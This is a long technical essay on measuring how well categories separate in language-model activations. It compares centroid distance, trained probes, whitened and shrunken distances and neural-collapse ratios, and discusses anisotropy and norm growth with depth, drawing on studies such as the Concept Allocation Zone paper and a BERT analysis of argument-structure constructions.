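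Results from medical questions are less favourable to trained probes. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four models to judge whether an answer to an exam question was correct. They wrote each question and answer in four styles, with the help of a language model, but trained the probes only on the textbook style. On the other three styles, the AUROC of logistic regression fell by an average of 0.095, while that of a difference-in-means probe at the same layer fell by 0.075. On clinical notes, the hardest style, the difference-in-means probe was better in all four models, by an average of 0.070.

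Mishra and colleagues suggest that the penalty made logistic regression rely too much on the textbook style. This explanation is odd because a heavier penalty would have brought logistic regression closer to the difference in means. The penalty seems more likely to have been too light. They fixed the penalty parameter C at 1.0, which in the usual software corresponds to Gao and colleagues' preset penalty, and they had only 800 training examples. Their result is a good argument against untuned probes but a weaker one against trained probes in general.

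Distance and accuracy can also move in opposite directions across layers. In *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?*, Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) computed both for 20 conventional sentences, such as "the dog is outside", and 20 idioms, such as "bite the bullet". In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy and centroid distance both rose with depth. In Gemma-3-1B, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from a high of 85% at the input layer to near chance by the final layer, while centroid distance rose to a peak at layer 25, just before the final output. Bollepally and colleagues think high variance or misaligned subspaces probably explain the mismatch.

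The Gaussian formulas would suggest high variance, but the study is too small to settle the question. With 40 sentences, misclassifying one changes accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Bollepally and colleagues also kept only 15 coordinates per layer, chosen for their contribution to the overall variance. A given difference between the averages tends to matter least in high-variance coordinates, so a probe on more coordinates might have done better in Gemma's late layers.

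### Directions incidental to the category

The main objection to these arguments is that a trained probe can rely on directions that have little to do with the category. Control tasks measure how much a probe memorises, but a probe can also score well on held-out examples by using an unrelated cue that separates the two classes in the dataset.

The Gaussian formulas show how a tiny cue can dominate a trained probe. Suppose the example with a difference of (4, 4) has a third coordinate that records whether a text ends with a full stop, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and class averages that differ by 0.5. The centroid distance increases only from 5.66 to 5.68, but the third coordinate alone is enough for 99.4% accuracy, and the best linear rule gives it a weight of 50, compared with 4 for the second coordinate. A researcher could easily conclude that the network represents the category clearly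 when the probe is mostly detecting full stops.

Saglam and colleagues provide a possible case. They gave models the same questions with and without a one-sentence instruction to think step by step, which adds about 15 tokens. A linear classifier distinguished the two versions even more reliably than it distinguished scientific fields. A fixed sentence is the kind of small, consistent difference that a classifier can exploit. However, this difference was not merely incidental, because adding the vector between the two centroids to the activations made the models answer step by step.

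Researchers can also remove a suspected cue and check whether the classes remain separable. Saglam and colleagues did this by masking the rarer words in the scientific abstracts. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at a masking threshold of 10%, but the other pairs remained separable until the threshold reached 50 to 60%. Vocabulary seems to explain the boundary between the two closest fields much better than the other boundaries.

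Centroids pick up such cues too, because a cue that differs between the classes also moves their averages. Centroid distance depends on how large that difference is, while a classifier also takes into account how much the cue varies within each class. Centroid distance is therefore less sensitive to small, consistent cues, but also to categories that the network encodes through small, consistent differences.

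A probe can even give weight to a coordinate that carries no information about the category by itself. Suppose the first coordinate is the category, coded as 1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, and the second coordinate is the same noise alone. The class averages differ only in the first coordinate, so the nearest-centroid rule ignores the second and classifies 54% of cases correctly. A probe that gives the two coordinates equal and opposite weights cancels the noise and classifies 100% correctly.

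*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) raises this problem for truthfulness. Suppose truth and some other feature have directions in activation space that aren't perpendicular. If the other feature varies independently of truth, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel that variation and so misses the truth direction. The paper proposes using the difference between the class averages instead, and reports that this classifies about as well as logistic regression while finding directions with more influence on the model's output. But the paper also includes a version of this method that corrects for the covariance. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) notes that the corrected version is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, the classifier built on Fisher's weights.

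Supporters of trained classifiers can accept most of this. It is legitimate for a probe to cancel noise, because a later layer of the network could do the same subtraction. An accuracy of 100% is good evidence that a linear rule can recover the category from the activations. But it is a mistake to treat the probe's weights as the direction in which the network encodes the category. Sadeghi and Becker show that, in the ideal case, multiplying Fisher's weights by the overall covariance of the activations recovers the direction of d.

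Their steering experiments suggest that the distinction matters in practice. They added directions from their family to the activations of a running model and compared the effects at strengths that disturbed its predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness, the direction that classified best shifted the model towards true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference between the centroids did. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well. In a wider test over ten layers, the best steering direction was closer than the best classifying direction to the difference between the centroids in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. These results favour using the centroids to find directions that change the model's behaviour. They don't support using centroid distance to measure separation, because that distance is only the length of d and doesn't include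 its direction.

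## The case for distances corrected for spread and direction

A trained probe corrects for the spread of activations, but only as a by-product of fitting its weights. Some researchers prefer to correct the distance between class averages directly, which lets them avoid training a classifier without assuming that activations spread equally in every direction. These corrections differ in how much of the shape of the spread they take into account.

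In the two-axis example from the previous section, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, the centroid distance is 4 whether the centroids differ by (4, 0) or by (0, 4). But the best linear rule is 58% accurate in the first case and 98% in the second, so a useful correction should give the two cases different distances.

### Dividing by the overall spread

The simplest correction divides by the typical distance of an example from its own centroid:

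scaled centroid distance = ‖a − b‖ / √( ½ (trace of S_A + trace of S_B) )

Here a and b are the centroids, and S_A and S_B are the within-class covariances. The ratio doesn't depend on the units of the activations. If every activation gets ten times longer, the numerator and the denominator both grow tenfold. A researcher can therefore compare LLaMA with Gemma, whose typical deviations are hundreds of times larger. The ratio also falls when scatter grows faster than distance. In the six-point example from the first section, it drops from 1.8 at layer 1 to 1.0 at layer 2, which agrees with the best straight line.

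But the trace adds up the variance in all directions, regardless of the direction in which the centroids differ. In the two-axis example, the trace is 100 + 1 = 101, and its square root is about 10.05. The scaled centroid distance is therefore 4/10.05, or about 0.4, in both cases, although accuracy is 58% in one and 98% in the other.

The scaled centroid distance still has some use as a lower bound on the Mahalanobis distance, because the variance along any one direction can't exceed the total variance. For Gaussian classes with the same covariance, a scaled distance of 0.4 guarantees that the best linear rule is right at least 58% of the time, but it sets no upper limit on that rule's accuracy.

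### Standardising each coordinate

Another option is to put every coordinate on the same scale before measuring any distances. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, introduced a measure of this kind called the generalized discrimination value. For each coordinate, they subtract the mean over all examples, divide by the standard deviation over all examples, and halve the result. Then they compute

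(average distance within classes − average distance between classes) / √p

where p is the number of coordinates and the distances are between pairs of examples. With shuffled labels the value is about zero, and it approaches −1 as the classes become perfectly separated.

Schilling and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't require adding a classifier to the network. In their view, the accuracy of a classifier attached to a hidden layer reflects the network and classifier together, not the network's first layers alone. They tested their measure on simple networks that classify images. In the final layer, it was about −0.4 for handwritten digits, −0.3 for pictures of clothing and −0.1 for a harder set of photographs. Test accuracy was also highest for the digits and lowest for the photographs.

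In the two-axis example, with very large samples, the generalized discrimination value is about −0.01 for a difference of (4, 0) and −0.32 for (0, 4). Standardising gives both coordinates the same spread, so a difference of 4 along the wide coordinate becomes tiny.

Standardising works here because the wide and narrow directions happen to line up with the coordinates. Rotating all the points by 45 degrees gives both coordinates the same variance, so standardising them changes only the overall scale, and the value for the well-separated classes moves from −0.32 to −0.05. A linear rule still separates these classes with 98% accuracy, because the boundary can rotate with the points.

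Schilling and colleagues observed this effect in a supplementary test. They generated 10,000 artificial datasets, for which the measure averaged −0.115, and applied a random linear transformation to each. The value changed by up to about 0.1 in either direction. They conclude that random transformations can improve or degrade the separability of classes. But random square matrices like theirs can practically always be undone, and a transformation that can be undone may change the measure without affecting whether a flat boundary separates two classes.

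### The ratio from neural collapse

Research on image classifiers produced a third correction. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described what happens when training continues after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training data. In the last layer, the examples of each class bunch ever more tightly around their centroid, and the centroids spread out evenly. They called this neural collapse and measured the bunching by

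trace( S_W S_B⁺ ) / C

where S_W is the average within-class covariance, S_B is the covariance of the C centroids around their overall mean, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. An ordinary inverse doesn't exist when there are more coordinates than centroids, since C centroids can differ in at most C − 1 directions. The ratio is zero when every example sits exactly on its centroid.

For two equally common classes whose centroids differ by d, the ratio simplifies to

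2 (d·S_W d) / (d·d)²

This formula uses only the scatter along d, so rotating the activations doesn't change its value. The ratio is 12.5 for (4, 0) and 0.125 for (0, 4), so it clearly distinguishes the two cases.

The ratio r corresponds exactly to the accuracy of the nearest-centroid rule, which is Φ(1/√(2r)) under the Gaussian assumptions of the previous section. The ratio therefore has the same weakness as that rule. For a difference of (4, 4), r is 3.2, which corresponds to an accuracy of 65%, while the best linear rule reaches 98%.

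Tomer Galanti, András György and Marcus Hutter proposed a simpler ratio than this one, the average within-class variance divided by the squared distance between centroids. It is the inverse square of the scaled centroid distance, and it equals 6.3 for both (4, 0) and (0, 4). Papers on neural collapse differ in which ratio they use, so a reader who sees "neural collapse" in a results table needs to check which one it is.

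### Whitening with a shrunken covariance

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for within-class spread in every direction, but it requires the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which doesn't exist if there are too few examples. Even with somewhat more examples than coordinates, the smallest variances tend to be underestimated, and dividing by them inflates the distance.

The usual remedy is to shrink the estimate towards a round cloud:

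S_λ = (1 − λ) Ŝ + λ v I

where Ŝ is the estimated covariance, v is its average variance per coordinate, I is the identity matrix and λ lies between 0 and 1. Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a widely used formula in 2004 for choosing λ from the data. With λ = 0 the result is the plain Mahalanobis distance. With λ = 1 every direction gets the same variance, and the result is the scaled centroid distance times √p. Shrinkage thus moves gradually from one measure to the other.

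A little shrinkage can change the distance a lot. The average variance in the example is 50.5, so λ = 0.1 raises the variance of the narrow coordinate from 1 to almost 6. The distance for (0, 4) then falls from 4 to 1.64, while the distance for (4, 0) hardly changes.

| | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled centroid distance | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Generalized discrimination value | −0.01 | −0.32 | −0.34 |
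| Neural-collapse ratio (lower is tighter) | 12.5 | 0.125 | 3.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.40 | 4.00 | 4.02 |
| Mahalanobis distance, λ = 0.1 | 0.41 | 1.64 | 1.69 |
| Nearest-centroid accuracy | 58% | 98% | 65% |
| Best linear accuracy | 58% | 98% | 98% |

Shrinkage does less harm to a classifier than to the distance. For (4, 4), a distance of 1.69 would suggest an accuracy of 80%, but a linear rule built from the same shrunken covariance gets 96% because its weights still point in nearly the right direction. The directions that classified best in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments correspond to a λ of about one half, so heavy shrinkage can work well on real activations. But if λ varies from layer to layer, it is hard to tell whether a change in the distance comes from the network or from λ.

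The distance also depends on which covariance is used. Some researchers whiten with the covariance of all examples instead of the within-class covariance. The gap between the classes then counts as part of the spread, and the distance between two equally common classes cannot exceed 2. In the example, it would be 0.39 for (4, 0) and 1.79 for (0, 4). The order is the same, but once classes are well separated, moving them further apart barely changes the distance.

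### How unequal the spread is in language models

This would matter little if activations were isotropic, meaning equally spread in every direction. The Mahalanobis distance would then equal the scaled centroid distance times √p, and because all layers of a transformer usually have the same width, both distances would rank the layers identically. Most of the evidence suggests that the spread is far from equal, but some of the best-known findings concern a different sense of "anisotropy", in which vectors point roughly the same way.

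Jiaqi Mu and Pramod Viswanath found in 2018 that word vectors share a large common component and a few dominant directions. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), these encode word frequency more than meaning. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh found that the context-dependent vectors of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 are also highly anisotropic, and *Shrink the longest* (2025) adds that anisotropy grows with the number of layers. But Ethayarajh measured anisotropy by the average cosine between the vectors of random words, which can be high even if the vectors spread equally in every direction, so his result is weaker evidence for correcting centroid distances than it may seem.

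William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel reported in 2021 that a few "rogue" dimensions, often only one to three, dominate cosine similarity in transformers, and that these aren't the dimensions that matter most to the models' behaviour. Standardising each coordinate, as the generalized discrimination value does, largely fixed the problem, since rogue dimensions are individual coordinates.

In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues described "massive activations", single values that can be thousands of times larger than the rest. They are nearly constant across inputs but occur only at certain tokens, such as the first token or a full stop. If every example has one, it cancels out of the distance between centroids. But if a researcher takes activations from the last token and only some texts end with a full stop, one coordinate could account for most of the within-class variance. The scaled centroid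 distance would then be close to zero even for classes that are easy to separate.

The most direct recent evidence comes from Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*. They passed about 500,000 tokens of educational web text through transformers and state-space models, and measured at every layer how much of the variance lies along a single direction. State-space models replace attention with a running summary of the text so far. One direction dominated in the transformers (Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B), while the variance was much more evenly spread in the state-space models (Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B). Concentration of variance along one direction is the kind of anisotropy that matters for centroid distances, because subtracting the mean doesn't remove it.

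### Whether transformers must be anisotropic

One explanation for anisotropy is that some words appear very often in a language model's training data and most appear rarely, which distorts their vectors during training. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, looked for anisotropy in models that should escape this effect, including transformers trained on data other than text. They also found it there and concluded that it is inherent to the architecture. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), an earlier version of their paper, attributes anisotropy to the attention mechanism in particular, but acknowledges that this part of the analysis covers only untrained layers.

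Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, answered with a counterexample, the Pythia models. They classify the large Pythia models as isotropic and report that training tunes the final normalisation step to make them so. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz agree that Pythia is less anisotropic than other transformers but find it much more anisotropic than state-space models. Both findings could be right, because Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured the residual stream before the final normalisation.

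Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also have good evidence that attention plays a part. They examined Jamba2, a model that mixes attention and state-space layers. The share of variance along the main direction rose after each attention layer and fell over the state-space layers that followed. Differences in training data can't explain this, since it happens inside a single model.

The data may contribute too. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) argue that the structure of language itself favours a layout with few dominant directions. They tracked the embeddings of individual tokens through the later part of training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens moved less than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between frequency and movement. In two EuroBERT models, the correlations were only −0.2 and 0.1. Bernas and colleagues suspect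 this is because EuroBERT was trained to fill in masked words, on data balanced across languages.

A researcher can decide whether to correct a distance by measuring the spread at the layers in question, without first settling the dispute. Models differ greatly in anisotropy. Among the token embeddings of six recent language models, *Kronecker Embeddings* reports about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most anisotropic model.

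### Whether categories lie along the wide directions

Unequal spread distorts centroid distance most if categories differ along narrow directions, like (0, 4) in the example. Some evidence suggests they do. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained probes to read facts, such as a person's occupation, from activations, then removed the directions with the most variance and retrained the probes. Accuracy fell about as much in transformers as in state-space models, although the main direction accounts for far more of the variance in transformers. A transformer's widest direction therefore does not seem to hold a disproportionate share of factual information, yet it dominates the trace and hence the scaled centroid distance.

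In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) studied the direction of the difference between averages in 17 models. For each of 27 concepts, such as male versus female or country versus capital, they averaged the differences between the activations of paired words. They compared the resulting vectors with the variance of each model's output vectors, which turn a final activation into a score for each possible next token. They ranked directions from most to least variance and, starting from the top, measured the share of the total variance in the directions needed to cover half of a vector's squared length. This share averaged 76% for random vectors and 93% for concept vectors, so concept vectors lie disproportionately in low-variance directions. The effect varies, though, and in Llama-3.2-3B the two figures were practically equal.

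One objection to this test is that subtracting one word's activation from its partner's cancels whatever the two share, which may lie mostly in high-variance directions. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the test in a few models with two other methods and got the same result. The first method used the weights of trained probes, which is weak support because a probe tends to give more weight to low-variance directions wherever the averages differ. The second used features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into a small number of active components. Finding these features involves no subtraction, so this result is better evidence against the objection.

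The main limitation here is that Acharya and colleagues used the variance of the output vectors, not the scatter of examples within a class. Another of their experiments shows why it is risky to substitute one for the other. They whitened with the covariance of the output vectors to carry concept vectors from one language to another, and this beat the unwhitened method in 50.3% of 68 comparisons. Whitening with the same variances assigned to random directions beat the unwhitened method in 51.0%. Whitening corrects a centroid distance only if the covariance describes how the examples scatter.

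### Shared offsets and cosine similarity

Some researchers compare centroids by the cosine of the angle between them instead of the distance. An offset that all activations share can change the cosine greatly but not the distance. For example, the distance between the centroids (100, 1) and (100, −1) is 2. Subtracting 100 from every first coordinate leaves it at 2 because the offset cancels.

The cosine between the centroids (100, 1) and (100, −1) is (100·100 − 1·1)/(100² + 1²) = 0.9998, so they look almost identical. Subtracting their mean moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1), where the cosine is −1 and they look like exact opposites, even though the classes haven't changed. This is why *Kronecker Embeddings*, following Mu and Viswanath, subtracts the mean before computing any cosines.

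Centring can also remove all the information from the cosine between centroids. If two classes are the same size and a researcher subtracts their joint mean, the centroids end up equally far from the origin on opposite sides, so their cosine is −1 however far apart they are. With six evenly spread classes, as in the Bloom's taxonomy study, every pair would have a cosine of −0.2, again at any distance. To get a meaningful cosine, the researcher has to subtract the mean of other data, such as a large sample of ordinary text.

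Centring does not correct for unequal spread, so a rogue dimension with a huge variance will still dominate most cosines. Unlike raw cosines, Euclidean distances are unaffected by shared offsets, so they need a correction only for spread.

### The Concept Allocation Zone study

*The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) makes the most extensive use of scaled centroid distance so far. Henry, an independent researcher, wanted to map how a concept forms across all of a network's layers instead of searching for a single best layer. The paper appeared in May 2026. This account follows the second version, from August, which corrected or withdrew many of the original claims.

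The study covers 35 language models from eight families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. For each concept, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 250 pairs of contrasting texts. Henry took the activation of the last token at every layer and computed the scaled centroid distance between the two sides, which gives one "separation curve" per concept and model.

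A Concept Allocation Zone is the stretch of layers around a peak in this curve, from the low point before it to the low point after it. Henry's software counts any peak that stands out by at least 0.5% of the curve's maximum. Because each zone begins where the last one ends, every layer belongs to some zone. For causation in GPT-2-XL, a single zone covers all 48 layers. Zones are a way to divide up the network, so finding one is not evidence that anything special happens there.

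Many curves have several peaks, with an average of 2.2 zones per concept and model. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the curve for temporal order peaks at layer 4 and again at layer 12. The direction between the class centroids also differs considerably from one peak to another. Across 34 combinations of concept and model, the average cosine between these directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 depending on the concept, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. Henry leaves open whether the network forms two separate representations or one that gradually turns. Either way, treating the highest point of the curve as "the layer where the concept is" would leave out the other peaks.

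Henry acknowledges that the measure isn't Fisher's criterion, that the best classifier's accuracy can differ between two layers with equal values, and that the measure need not rise and fall with linear separability when activations are anisotropic. Henry decided against the Mahalanobis distance because inverting the covariance is unreliable in so many dimensions without shrinkage. This is a reasonable choice, but it means that a peak in the curve may not be a peak in separability. The highest value for credibility in GPT-2-XL is 1.17. If the classes were Gaussian with the same covariance, the best linear rule would be at least 72% accurate at that value, but its accuracy could be nearly 100%.

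Anisotropy also affects the score each zone gets. The score is higher if a single direction accounts for a large share of the variance at the peak, which Henry calls coherence. But Henry computes coherence from both classes together, so the dominant direction may have nothing to do with the concept. That seems likely in many transformers, given what Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found. A rogue dimension could therefore raise a zone's score.

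The positions of the peaks are less stable than they appear on the curves. In the first version, credibility in GPT-2-XL peaked at layer 29 of 48, but after Henry recomputed everything with the full 250 pairs, it peaked at layer 45. The same correction reduced the average number of zones from 3.4 to 2.2. In a companion paper, Henry replaced Claude's texts with pairs from 14 different models, and the typical peak moved by about 9% of the network's depth.

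Some of the texts also don't represent the intended concept. When people checked the pairs for a larger set of 17 concepts, they found that 14 concepts were represented well, but none of the ten pairs they checked for moral valence were. Those pairs contrasted good with bad, when they should have contrasted moral content with its absence. Neither a centroid distance nor a probe can reveal such a mistake, because both will still separate the wrong categories.

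Henry published seven predictions before running the full analysis, and the second version confirms none of them. The first version reported one as supported and another, that concepts form in a similar order in different models, as partly supported. For that second prediction, the typical rank correlation with the average order was 0.47 in the first version but 0.05 in the second, and Henry couldn't fully reconstruct how the earlier figure was calculated. A different rule for choosing each concept's main peak brings the correlation back up to 0.43, so the conclusion depends heavily on how one reads a curve with several peaks.

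The most relevant failed prediction is about the network's use of the concept. Henry expected that deleting the concept's direction would work best in the middle of a zone, suppressing the concept most with the least damage to everything else. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, deletion suppressed the concept about equally well at any layer after the concept had formed. The damage was lowest in late layers, so the best place to intervene was after the zone. The companion paper reports more generally that causal effects are strongest away from the layer where separation peaks. Deleting the direction had almost no effect in some high-scoring zones in early layers, but it reduced the final separation by about 30% in lower-scoring zones in deep layers.

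Other results from the companion paper are more favorable to the zones, but they come from a test that is partly circular, as Henry points out. Deleting the direction in the faintest zones reduced separation by at least 20 percentage points in 98% of cases, compared with 28% for layers far from any peak. Separation is the distance between the centroids, so deleting the direction between them reduces it to zero at that layer by construction. Only the part of the drop that persists to the final layer is informative. The test also compares layers chosen for high separation with layers that have low separation. In a pilot test that measured the models' next-word predictions instead, deleting the direction at a peak worked no better than deleting it at matched control layers.

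The study gives good reason to examine the whole curve, but little reason to conclude that the network does its processing at the layers where the curve peaks.

### Four constructions in BERT

*A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports a corrected distance alongside a trained probe. Liu and Wu collected 800 sentences from works of fiction, 200 for each of four English sentence patterns: the resultative ("She painted the wall red"), caused motion ("He pushed the cart into the garage"), the ditransitive ("She gave him a book") and the way construction ("He fought his way to the top"). They fed the sentences to BERT, which has 12 layers and 768 coordinates per activation.

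At each layer, Liu and Wu computed the generalized discrimination value for a token that BERT adds to summarise the sentence. They also trained linear support vector machines on that token and on others, such as the verb and the object, and tested them with five-fold cross-validation.

| | Generalized discrimination value | Probe accuracy (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | close to its weakest | near 25% |
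| Layer 2 | strengthening | above 90% |
| Layer 4 | about −0.072, the strongest | above 90% |
| Layers 5 to 12 | slightly weaker, then flat | above 90% |

The average gap between distances within the four patterns and distances between them peaks at layer 4, which Liu and Wu call the point of optimal linear separability. The probe results don't support that description, because the probes already do very well at layer 2 and stay at that level. The gap in distances can change even if a flat boundary separates the patterns equally well at every layer.

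The value of −0.072 is also close to zero on a scale where −1 means perfect separation, even though the corresponding accuracy is above 90%. Averaging over many coordinates can cause this. Suppose two Gaussian classes differ by four standard deviations along one coordinate out of 768 and not at all along the others. A linear rule can separate them with 98% accuracy, but their generalized discrimination value is only about −0.0007, because the other 767 coordinates contribute most of the distance between any two points. Schilling and colleagues describe the measure as independent of the number of dimensions. That is true when the added coordinates are copies of existing ones, as in their test, but not when they are noise.

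The probe results also need some caution. Accuracy jumps from chance to over 90% in a single layer, which is surprisingly abrupt. The object in the way construction is always the word "way", so a probe on the object could identify those sentences from that word alone. Guessing among the other three patterns would then make it right about half the time overall. BERT's first layer should still contain each word's identity, so near-chance accuracy there is hard to explain and may point to a problem with the analysis. Liu and Wu report no control for vocabulary, so some of the 90% in later layers may come from words such as "way" rather than the sentence pattern.

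## Whether a distance that grows with depth shows growing separation

Raimondi and Gabbrielli took the rising distances between Bloom levels as a sign that deeper layers amplify the distinctions. That follows only if distances are comparable across layers. In most transformers they aren't, because activation norms grow with depth.

Suppose a researcher multiplies every activation at some layer by ten. The centroids are averages, so they end up ten times as far apart. Every example also ends up ten times as far from its own centroid, so the classes overlap as much as before. A linear boundary makes the same predictions if the researcher divides its weights by ten.

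The same thing can happen between two layers of one network. Suppose the centroids are 2 apart at the first layer, where each class has a standard deviation of 10 in every direction, and 20 apart at the second, where the standard deviation is 100. If the classes are Gaussian and equally common, the best boundary at both layers lies a tenth of a standard deviation from each centroid and classifies 54% of examples correctly. A plot of centroid distance would show a tenfold rise, even though the classes are almost impossible to tell apart at either layer.

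Scale can also affect trained probes. The usual penalty in logistic regression is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If the activations are ten times larger, a probe can produce the same outputs with weights a tenth the size, which cuts the penalty to a hundredth. So if a researcher uses the same penalty setting at every layer and doesn't rescale the activations, the penalty restrains the probe less as the activations grow. Standardising the coordinates before training largely avoids this.

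### How much longer activations get

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that the length, or norm, of the residual stream vector grows roughly exponentially with depth in many models. In GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, to almost five times its initial value over that range.

Newer models show the same trend at very different rates. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that over the layers it analyses, the norm grows by a factor of 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B, 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) covers five layers in each of three models and reports factors of 3.1 for GPT-J, 3.7 for Pythia and 8.8 for Llama. At each of those layers, the norm in GPT-J and Pythia is 4.8 to 20.1 times the norm in Llama.

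*GEMS* (2026) lists the norm layer by layer for a single prompt, and it rises from 2.1 at layer 0 to 4.7 at layer 5, 12.1 at layer 16 and 39.7 at layer 25. If all the activations in that model grew in proportion, every centroid distance would be about 19 times as large at layer 25 as at layer 0, but the classes would overlap just as much.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) computes a vector for each of 171 emotions in a 46-layer Gemma 2 model by averaging the activations for stories about that emotion and subtracting the average over all emotions. The typical length of these vectors also grows almost steadily with depth and is greatest at the last layer. The paper nevertheless does its main analysis at layer 31 and treats a vector's length as a matter of scale, not of the emotion's importance or intensity. It seems sensible to treat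 centroid distances the same way.

### Why adding makes the stream longer

Each layer adds an output u to the stream h, and the new length follows from

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·u + ‖u‖²

If u is perpendicular to h, the middle term is zero and the squared lengths add. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses this to show that after L independent outputs of length one, the stream has a length of about √L, or 5.7 after 32 layers. If the outputs all point the same way, their lengths add and the stream reaches a length of 32. Real outputs fall between these two cases. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that growth can be close to linear early in training, when outputs point in roughly the same direction as the original embedding.

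Exponential growth of the stream requires the layers' outputs to get longer too. A late layer has to add a much longer vector than an early one to have the same effect, because an output of length one hardly changes the direction of a stream of length 30. This longer output then lengthens the stream further for the layers above. To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, a layer has to add a vector about 30% as long as the stream if the two are perpendicular, but only 4.5% as long if they point the same way. In GPT-2-XL, the outputs would be too short to explain the growth if they were all perpendicular to the stream, so they must partly line up with it.

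*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle of the model and stays low until the last few layers.

The distance between two class centroids will tend to grow with depth, along with everything else, if later layers respond at all to the difference between the centroids and write their responses at a larger scale. This growth is not specific to any particular category.

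### What later layers read

In most current language models, attention and the MLP don't read the stream directly. They read a normalised copy, and then add their output to the original. The most common kind of normalisation, RMSNorm, computes each coordinate of the copy as

γᵢ hᵢ / √(average of the squared coordinates of h)

where γᵢ is a learned number for that coordinate, called its gain. (An older kind, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the coordinates.) If h gets ten times longer, the numerator and the denominator both grow tenfold and the copy stays the same. The next block's computation therefore depends far more on the direction of the stream than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out.

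The gains also help to explain how late layers produce longer output vectors even though normalisation keeps resetting the scale of their inputs. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, examined 16 language models from 9 families and found that the gains tend to grow with depth, especially those applied before the MLP. They then designed a scheme that sets the gains of all layers with a few shared numbers, and models trained with it predicted text better than standard ones. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, the variance of the stream was 4 to 100 times that of the standard design, so its activations were roughly 2 to 10 times as long. Centroid distances would presumably be several times larger too, for reasons unrelated to any category.

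For later layers, the relevant quantity is the distance between centroids relative to the norm of the residual stream. If the distance doubles from 2 to 4 while the norm grows from 10 to 40, the distance falls from a fifth of the norm to a tenth.

Normalisation can even hide a difference completely. Suppose every activation of class A is (10, 0) and every activation of class B is (20, 0). The centroids are 10 apart, but the normalised copies are identical, so the next part of the network gives the same output for both classes. If that output is (0, 10), adding it to the stream gives (10, 10) for A and (20, 10) for B. These vectors point in different directions, so they remain different after normalisation, and later parts of the network can give different outputs for A and B.

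BERT, by contrast, normalises the stream itself after every addition, which keeps the norm from building up in this way. Scale is therefore less of a concern for Liu and Wu's study of sentence patterns than for studies of Llama, Qwen or Gemma.

### Dividing by norm or by spread

Dividing a centroid distance by the average norm of the activations at that layer, or by the within-class spread, removes the effect of scale. Both methods cancel a uniform tenfold enlargement of the activations, but their results can differ greatly if a few coordinates have very large values that all examples share.

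In this example, each activation has two coordinates. The first is 100 for every example at every layer. The two classes differ only in the second coordinate, where their averages are equally far from zero, one positive and one negative.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation within classes | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Average norm (root mean square) | 100 | 101 | 102 |
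| Distance divided by norm | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Distance divided by spread | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Best linear accuracy | 84% | 84% | 69% |

Dividing by the norm barely helps here, because the norm is almost entirely the shared coordinate. The normalized distance rises tenfold between layers 1 and 2, although overlap is unchanged, and stays the same between layers 2 and 3, although accuracy falls by 15 points. Dividing by the spread gives the right result in both cases, because the shared coordinate never varies and so adds nothing to the spread.

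Massive activations produce coordinates like this in real models. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) finds that norms within a layer vary little from prompt to prompt in seven models, but notes that a few coordinates carry a disproportionate share of the norm. The average norm is therefore easy to estimate, but it may mostly reflect coordinates unrelated to the category.

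I would expect the spread to be the better divisor for nearly every question about separation.

Dividing the distance by the norm measures only how large the difference is compared with everything else in the stream. A small ratio may not matter much even for later layers, because the gains and the weights after them can enlarge some coordinates and shrink others.

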